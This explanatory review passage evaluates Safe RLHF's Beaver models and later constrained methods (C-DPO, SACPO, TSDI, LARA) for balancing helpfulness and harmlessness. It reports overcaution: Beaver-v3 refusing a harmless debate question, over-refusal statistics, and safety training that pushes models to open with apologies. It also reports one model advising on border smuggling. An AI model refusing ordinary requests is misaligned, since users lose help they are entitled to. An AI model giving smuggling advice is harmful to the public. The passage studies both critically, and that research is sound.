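A weight of 0.6 breaks the limit, while 0.65 loses nearly all the helpfulness. Someone who tried only 0.5 and 1, neighbouring values in the experiment by Dai and colleagues, would miss the right weight and might conclude that fixed weighting doesn't work. Real training covers thousands of prompts with different trade-offs, so the overall balance should change more gradually, but seven values between 0.01 and 100 still leave wide gaps.

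The experiment shows that an adaptive λ can find a better balance in one run than seven guesses at a fixed weight did. This is a practical advantage because each guess requires a training run. The experiment doesn't show that an adaptive λ beats the best fixed weight. Huang and colleagues consider the changing λ a weakness because each adjustment relies on a policy that has only partly adapted to the previous λ. They instead calculate the weight first and then train once.

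An adaptive λ could still help, because the theory assumes that training reaches the optimum, and real runs stop short of it. Beaver-v1's published training curve covers only about 300 steps. A changing λ affects what the policy learns first, and over such a short run this could affect the final policy. Dai and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would fix λ at the value where Safe RLHF settled, keep everything else the same, and repeat both the fixed and adaptive runs several times.

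It is also unclear whether both methods had the same KL penalty. Safe RLHF applies the penalty to both the reward and the cost, so its strength relative to R − λ · C grows in proportion to 1 + λ. Dai and colleagues don't explain how they scaled it in the fixed-weight runs. If they added one ordinary KL penalty to R − 100 · C, it would have been at least 50 times weaker, relative to the scores, than the penalty in Safe RLHF at λ = 100. A penalty that weak could easily be enough to make a policy over-optimise harmlessness. The mismatch would be at most threefold at weights of 1 and 2, so it would have the least effect on the most important comparisons.

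### How far to trust the evaluation

Dai and colleagues built their own evaluation set because they knew of none that covered both helpfulness and harmlessness. They wrote some prompts for the 14 harm categories, took others from public datasets, and held back 10% of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. The public prompts were new to the models, but the researchers had developed the red-team prompts by attacking Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2. This makes the test harder for those two models, while Beaver-v3 had already trained on similar attacks by the same people. Some of Beaver-v3's lead over the earlier versions therefore comes from the choice of test prompts.

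In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) point out another weakness in the original study's helpfulness scores, which were measured on the same red-team prompts as harmlessness. A judge may well rate a careful refusal of a dangerous question as the more helpful response. In their early experiments, Beaver-v2 and a model trained only for safety both scored higher on helpfulness than the researchers thought they deserved. The researchers therefore switched to 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and kept the red-team prompts for harmlessness.

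In the original study, the researchers separated helpfulness and harmlessness for human annotators, but they also partly recombined the two in their instructions to GPT-4, the automatic judge. When judging harmlessness, GPT-4 was supposed to favour the response that "follows the user's instructions and provides harmless information", and responses that were already safe were expected to add more helpful information.

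The test was probably small. Wachi and colleagues count 83 red-team prompts in the Safe RLHF study. With 83 comparisons, a win rate of 80% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. (The harm rate judged by humans must rest on more labels, since no whole number out of 83 gives 2.45%.) Dai and colleagues give no error bars and don't report repeating their training runs with different random seeds. These omissions matter little for the comparison with Alpaca-7B, where the differences are huge, but they matter for the runs with fixed weights of 1 and 2, which came closest to Safe RLHF.

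The researchers chose which version of each model to test by checking versions from several points in training with the unified scoring models and a small human evaluation. They did this for every method, so it shouldn't favour Safe RLHF, but it may raise all the scores a little if the small evaluation reused prompts from the full one, as their description suggests. The unified models were also trained on the same three rounds of data as the models that guided training, so they are likely to make some of the same errors. Human judgements are a better check, although the project's annotators supplied those too.

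All the Beaver models start from Alpaca-7B, which the researchers chose partly because it gave both harmful and harmless responses. A model that fails on half the test has more room to improve than a better-trained one. The Beaver models also handle only single questions, not conversations. The researchers acknowledge this limit, their use of an old base model, and their lack of good example answers.

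Peng and colleagues provide some outside evidence from applying Safe RLHF to Llama 3.2-3B. The model became safer but its average reward fell, and Beaver-v1 showed the same pattern in their tests. The safety gain therefore seems to carry over to another model in a weaker form, while the helpfulness gain may depend on the later rounds or on how the original study measured it. None of these problems could plausibly explain the fall in harmful responses from 53% to 2% on the kinds of prompt in the original test.

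### Does Beaver refuse too much?

Dai and colleagues wanted a model that is "helpful, safe, and willing to respond", not one that is safe because it refuses anything risky. Wachi and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF often produces exaggerated safety, or over-refusal, but they say this in their introduction without giving a refusal rate.

One published red-teaming example gives some support to the charge. The prompt asked for the advantages of restricting access to education. Beaver-v2 mentioned less crowded schools and places for students with the necessary ability, which is roughly the usual case for selective admissions. The researchers present this response as a successful attack. Beaver-v3 refused to explain any advantages and argued for equal access instead. Some people would prefer that response, but Beaver-v2's would have been more useful to a student preparing for a debate.

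The training data may encourage this kind of refusal. Between 27% and 30% of the prompts in each round were unrelated to safety, which should help the model keep answering ordinary questions. But Dai and colleagues don't describe any group of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as the novelist's lock-picking question that Pandit and colleagues tried. If the cost model penalises even a cautious answer to such a question, training could teach the policy to avoid the whole subject.

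Two benchmarks test for over-refusal: XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts, and OR-Bench, which consists of harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones. Refusal rates for the Beaver models don't seem to be available on either. In the *XSTest* paper (2023), one version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%, while GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Llama 2 was trained with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, so separating the two does not guarantee that a model will avoid over-refusal.

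Nor can a low harm rate stand in for the missing measurement. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.032). These are four of their results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Refused harmless prompts | Gave unsafe responses to harmful prompts |
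|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen and Llama are almost equally safe by this measure, but Llama refuses harmless requests about 14 times as often. Airavata does badly on both measures. With only 21 models, the data are compatible with a true correlation of about 0.4 in either direction, so they don't show that the two rates are unrelated. The models also differ in many ways besides safety training, and making a given model safer could still make it refuse more harmless requests. Even so, Beaver-v3's 2.45% harm rate is consistent with a refusal rate like Qwen's or one like Llama's. Al Hasan and Biswas's two AI judges gave very similar measurements of over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful compliance, so Beaver's missing over-refusal rate should be easier to measure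 than its harm rate.

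## Later methods that simplify or extend Safe RLHF

Most of the later methods keep Safe RLHF's goal but replace its training algorithm. They start from the formula for the best policy at a given λ:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((R − λ · C) / β)

Reinforcement learning pushes a policy towards this distribution bit by bit. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, gets there with ordinary supervised training. It rearranges the formula so that the policy's own probabilities express the score:

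R − λ · C = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute it, because it covers every possible response, but two responses to the same prompt share it, so it drops out of the difference between their scores. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss for a pair in which y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the other:

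−log σ(β · log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)])

If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of y⁺ and halves that of y⁻, the formula gives y⁺ only a 53% chance of winning. A 73% chance requires their relative probability to change by a factor of about 22,000. Small changes per token are enough to produce this, since a 10% increase on each token compounds to that factor over about 100 tokens.

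DPO requires pairs ranked by R − λ · C, but the Safe RLHF annotators ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Using DPO also requires finding a value for λ.

### Updating λ between runs of DPO

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, solve both problems with trained scoring models. Their method, C-DPO, takes 15,000 response pairs from BeaverTails and scores each response once with the group's released reward and cost models. In each training cycle, it labels the response with the higher R − λ · C in each pair as preferred, then trains the policy on these labels with DPO. The new policy answers 1,000 prompts four times each, and C-DPO adjusts λ based on the average cost of the answers. With a limit of zero and a step size of 0.04, for example, an average cost of 5 raises λ by 0.2. Over 15 cycles, λ fell from 0.5 to about 0.4.

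The whole C-DPO procedure runs on one GPU, but it simplifies the labeling. The theory requires random labels, so that a response with a slightly higher score wins only slightly more than half the time. C-DPO always picks the response with the higher score, which discards the size of the difference, so even a perfect DPO run wouldn't produce exactly the policy in the formula.

Liu and colleagues compared the results on 2,000 BeaverTails test prompts, with five responses to each:

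| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 after supervised training | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO on helpfulness alone | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |

Both C-DPO models got higher reward scores than Beaver-v1, but they started from Llama 2, while Beaver-v1 started from Alpaca-7B, which is based on the older LLaMA. Liu and colleagues had already fine-tuned Llama 2 on all of BeaverTails before applying C-DPO. The scores in the table also come from the same reward and cost models that supplied C-DPO's training labels. A method that optimises for a scoring model should score well on that model, whether or not people would agree with the scores.

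The model with λ = 0.4 shows how much harm safety compensation can hide. It counts as the best solution because it has the highest reward of any model whose average cost is below zero, but its costs vary so much that close to half its responses would have costs above zero if the costs followed a bell curve. Asked how to smuggle goods across a border, it gave advice on choosing a route and avoiding customs officers, while the model with λ = 1 talked about licences and customs declarations. Beaver-v1's average cost was far below its limit, so a good part of its safety may come from overshooting the limit.

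### Helpfulness first, then harmlessness

Wachi and colleagues avoid scoring models altogether. Their method, SACPO, relies on the fact that exp(a + b) = exp(a) · exp(b), which splits the formula for the best policy in two:

π(y|x) ∝ [π_ref(y|x) · exp(R/β)] · exp(−λ · C / β)

Once rescaled to sum to one, the part in square brackets is the policy that ordinary training for helpfulness would produce. The whole expression then has the same form, with that helpful policy as the starting model, −C as the reward and β/λ as the KL penalty. One can therefore run DPO on the helpfulness rankings, then again on the harmlessness rankings with the new penalty. With β = 0.1 and λ = 4, the second penalty is 0.025, which lets the policy move further for safety than for helpfulness.

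The two steps can use different prompts and different algorithms. This is an advantage over multi-objective DPO (MODPO), a 2023 method that trains on a weighted sum of reward and safety instead of setting a limit. According to Wachi and colleagues, MODPO needs both reward and safety judgements of the responses to each prompt, and still needs scoring models.

SACPO doesn't find λ. The researchers tried four values of β/λ and looked at the results. This is fixed weighting again, although each step takes only about an hour on eight GPUs. The cost limit also disappears in practice, because DPO learns only from rankings, which have no zero point from which to measure a limit.

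P-SACPO, a variant of SACPO, reduces the computation needed to search for a good balance between helpfulness and safety. It averages the weights of the helpful policy with those of a version retrained with a deliberately large λ. A developer can try different mixtures of the two without further training. Averaging weights often works reasonably well for networks that share a starting point, as these do.

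The main test used Alpaca-7B and a PKU-SafeRLHF dataset of about 30,000 pairs, a setup Wachi and colleagues consider equivalent to the one used to train Beaver-v1. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with Alpaca-7B's on the 129 ordinary prompts and the 83 red-team prompts.

| Model | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver-v1 | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| DPO on helpfulness alone | 79.2% | 49.0% |
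| DPO on harmlessness alone | 60.5% | 81.1% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.1 | 73.1% | 57.2% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.05 | 72.2% | 69.7% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.025 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.01 | 62.7% | 79.3% |
| P-SACPO, 75% safety-trained model | 76.4% | 76.8% |

SACPO at 0.025 beats Beaver-v1 by 9 points on helpfulness and 11 on harmlessness. The reported errors of around one point come from having GPT-4 judge the same responses three times, so they don't include variation from the choice of prompts. If the two models had been tested on separate samples of this size, gaps of up to about 12 and 13 points could be due to chance. Using the same prompts for both probably narrows that margin, but the researchers also tried 16 two-step settings and three mixtures, and the best of many settings tends to look better than it is. P-SACPO's 17-point lead on helpfulness is less likely to be due to chance.

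The third row of the table shows that DPO on the harmlessness rankings alone matches Beaver-v1 on helpfulness and beats it by 12 points on harmlessness. Much of SACPO's advantage over Beaver-v1 may therefore come from DPO suiting this small dataset better than PPO, rather than from training in two steps. Compared with DPO on harmlessness alone, the two steps add about 8 points of helpfulness at the 0.025 setting, with almost no loss of harmlessness.

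Real training also departs from the theory in places. In theory, the order of the steps shouldn't matter, and it usually made little difference. But one model trained for harmlessness first and helpfulness second was less helpful than Alpaca-7B, with a win rate of 42.8%. When KTO, an algorithm that learns from single responses marked good or bad, replaced DPO in the safety step, the step left harmlessness roughly unchanged. Wachi and colleagues don't have a firm explanation for either result.

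### Finding λ before training

Huang and colleagues calculate λ before they train anything. Put the best policy for each λ back into the constrained objective, and what remains is a function of λ alone:

D(λ) = β · average over prompts of log(average over responses of exp((R − λ · (C + d)) / β))

The inner average uses responses from the starting model, so computing it requires no new policy. D is convex (bowl-shaped), and the right weight is the λ ≥ 0 where D is lowest. The slope of D at any λ is the negative of the amount by which the corresponding policy would exceed the limit. If that policy would be too harmful, the slope is negative and the search moves to a higher λ.

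In the earlier invented example, the starting model gives an unsafe answer and a refusal equally often. D is 2.931 at λ = 0.5 and 4.931 at λ = 1. Its minimum is 2.737, at λ = 0.6113, the weight that brings the average cost to exactly zero. The search for this minimum takes a fraction of a second.

In the experiments, Alpaca-7B generated 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the Beaver-v1 reward and cost models scored them. The same scores can be reused for any safety limit. After finding λ, the researchers randomly drew preference labels for response pairs from the Bradley-Terry formula, as the theory requires, and ran DPO once. A second version doesn't need reward or cost models. It trains one policy for helpfulness and one for safety, then scores responses by how much training changed each policy's probability of producing them.

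They also set the limit relative to the starting model, requiring the new policy to be safer by a chosen margin. This suits scores without a meaningful zero. They tried eight margins between −1.4 and 5.4, and the finished models' safety scores came close to the predictions.

That agreement is reassuring, because the calculation could easily have gone wrong. At β = 0.1, a response that scores one point higher than another gets about 22,000 times as much weight, so the best few of the 128 responses can dominate the average for a prompt. If the ideal policy favours answers that Alpaca-7B almost never gives, the sample will miss them. But the check used the same cost model that had supplied the scores, so it shows only that the method can hit a target on that model's scale, not that it makes responses safer by human standards.

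Huang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo for a more independent comparison, with Safe RLHF's prompts for safety and ordinary prompts for helpfulness. They report that the version with scoring models had the best trade-off curve between safety and helpfulness of the methods they tested, including Beaver-v1 and plain DPO.

### Weak spots behind a good average

All these comparisons treat harmlessness as one quantity. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (Tran, Wachi and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the SACPO researchers, examines separate kinds of harm. The researchers gave the models 4,488 red-team prompts from SALAD-Bench, which they grouped into 16 categories. Two safety classifiers, MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3, judged the responses. Helpfulness again measures GPT-4's preference for a model's responses over Alpaca-7B's on ordinary prompts. The last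 row shows the researchers' own method.

| Model | Helpfulness win rate | Privacy, safe (MD-Judge) | Adult content, safe (MD-Judge) | Adult content, safe (Llama Guard 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.9% | 52.0% |
| Beaver-v1 | 59.7% | 89.0% | 53.9% | 76.5% |
| Beaver-v2 | 40.3% | 100% | 77.9% | 94.1% |
| Beaver-v3 | 58.5% | 100% | 62.3% | 92.6% |
| SACPO | 68.2% | 94.1% | 55.9% | 78.9% |
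| SACPO-style training with TSDI | 67.1% | 99.3% | 76.5% | 90.7% |

Adult content was the weakest category for every model after safety training, according to both classifiers. Yet the starting model, Alpaca-7B, was worse on privacy than on adult content, and the adult-content examples in the training data were neither unusually few nor unusually poor.

The measured severity of the weakness depends heavily on the classifier. Beaver-v3 scores 62.3% with one and 92.6% with the other. In response to a test prompt about how it felt about being tied up and dominated, Beaver-v3 described an intimate experience that requires trust and consent. Whether that response is unsafe depends mostly on what a developer wants the product to discuss, and it is far less serious than leaking someone's address.

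In the table, MD-Judge rated Beaver-v3 safer than SACPO in all 16 categories, so SACPO's harmlessness advantage is only over Beaver-v1. Beaver-v3 had two more rounds of data, though, and SACPO was still more helpful.

The Beaver models looked much less helpful on ordinary prompts than in the original study. GPT-4 preferred Beaver-v3 to Alpaca-7B 58.5% of the time, compared with the 80% implied by the original Elo scores, and it preferred Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v2. This fits the suspicion that careful refusals of dangerous questions had inflated the original helpfulness scores.

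Tran and colleagues tried to fix the weak category by cleaning the data. They removed 577 pairs, about 2% of the total, in which MD-Judge rated the response labeled safer as clearly less safe. With the same training settings, the models became safer but less helpful, much as they would have with a stronger safety step.

The researchers had more success with a side effect of safety training: their models sometimes refused harmless requests, often opening with "I'm sorry" or "Unfortunately". To test whether this depended on the prompt, they fed 500 strings of random tokens to a model before and after safety training. The training made tokens such as "Sorry" and "cannot" more likely even after these strings, and stronger training increased the effect. Deleting nearly 2,000 training examples that began with refusals didn't eliminate it.

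Their correction, token-level safety-debiased inference (TSDI), requires no training. It measures the average change for each token at each of the first 20 positions and subtracts it whenever the model writes a response. In the model they chose for the table, helpfulness rose from 59% to 67% and safety stayed about the same. In some of the least helpful models, the apology disappeared but the rest of the answer was still useless. The tests covered models trained in the SACPO style, so it is unclear whether the Beaver models have the same bias.

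### Choosing among responses instead of retraining

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, from July 2026, introduces LARA, a method that also calculates λ in advance but skips training. It finds λ by minimising the same convex function on a small set of prompts, then uses R − λ · C as a score to steer an unchanged model. In the simplest version, "best-of-N", the model writes N responses and the user gets the one with the highest score. Other versions use the score to adjust the choice of each token.

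A developer who wants a stricter limit can recalculate λ in moments. But every user request requires generating N responses and scoring them with two models, whereas training would require its extra computation only once.

The paper presents best-of-N as the case where the theory holds exactly. That seems slightly overstated, since picking the top response is not the same as drawing responses with probabilities proportional to exp(score/β), and how closely the two match depends on N and β. The paper also proves that the estimate of λ approaches the right value as samples grow, but the constants are so large that, with scores between −1 and 1, λ of at most 1 and β = 0.1, the theorem guarantees nothing until there are more than 10^60 responses per prompt. The experiment is better evidence, because for both models in the main tests, a λ below the calculated one broke the limit and a higher one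 gave up reward unnecessarily.

Those models were Llama 3.2-3B and Qwen 2.5-3B. The researchers trained new reward and cost models on BeaverTails rankings, without the safe/unsafe labels, so the cost limit is again not clearly connected to what people call unsafe. On 1,024 test prompts, they compared LARA with Safe RLHF and with SafeDPO, a 2025 method that addresses the same constrained problem through supervised training.

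For Llama, Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness according to both the released Beaver "unified" scoring models and GPT-4o mini. By the Beaver scores, best-of-N with LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO and close to it on harmlessness. GPT-4o mini rated the two about equally. The versions that adjust each token did worse, and by the Beaver scores they were less helpful than the unmodified model. Nearly three years after its release, Safe RLHF therefore still outperformed the simpler methods, although it was the only method in the comparison that trained with a full reinforcement learning loop.

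By the Beaver scores, best-of-N was highly harmful with λ = 0 and much less harmful with the calculated λ of 0.6, but GPT-4o mini gave the two settings similar ratings. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o mini merging helpfulness and harmlessness. Its ratings of the two qualities had a correlation of 0.73 across methods, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver scores, so a gain on one could hide a loss on the other. The researchers recommend the Beaver models for measuring the trade-off.

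Another possibility is that choosing the best of N by one set of scores mostly finds responses that similar scoring models overrate. LARA's own models were trained on BeaverTails, and the unified Beaver models were trained on closely related data from the same group, so the two sets could easily share errors. GPT-4o mini can detect the effect of λ, since it rated all three token-by-token versions as more harmless when λ was higher.

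The Beaver scoring models have stayed in use longer than the chatbots they were built to train. Both Liu et al. and Huang et al. used the first-round versions for training and evaluation, and the 2026 LARA experiments used the unified versions to rank models from newer families. Scoring models are less reliable on unfamiliar responses, so the unified cost model's 14% error rate on safety labels could well be higher on responses from Llama 3.2 or Qwen 2.5.
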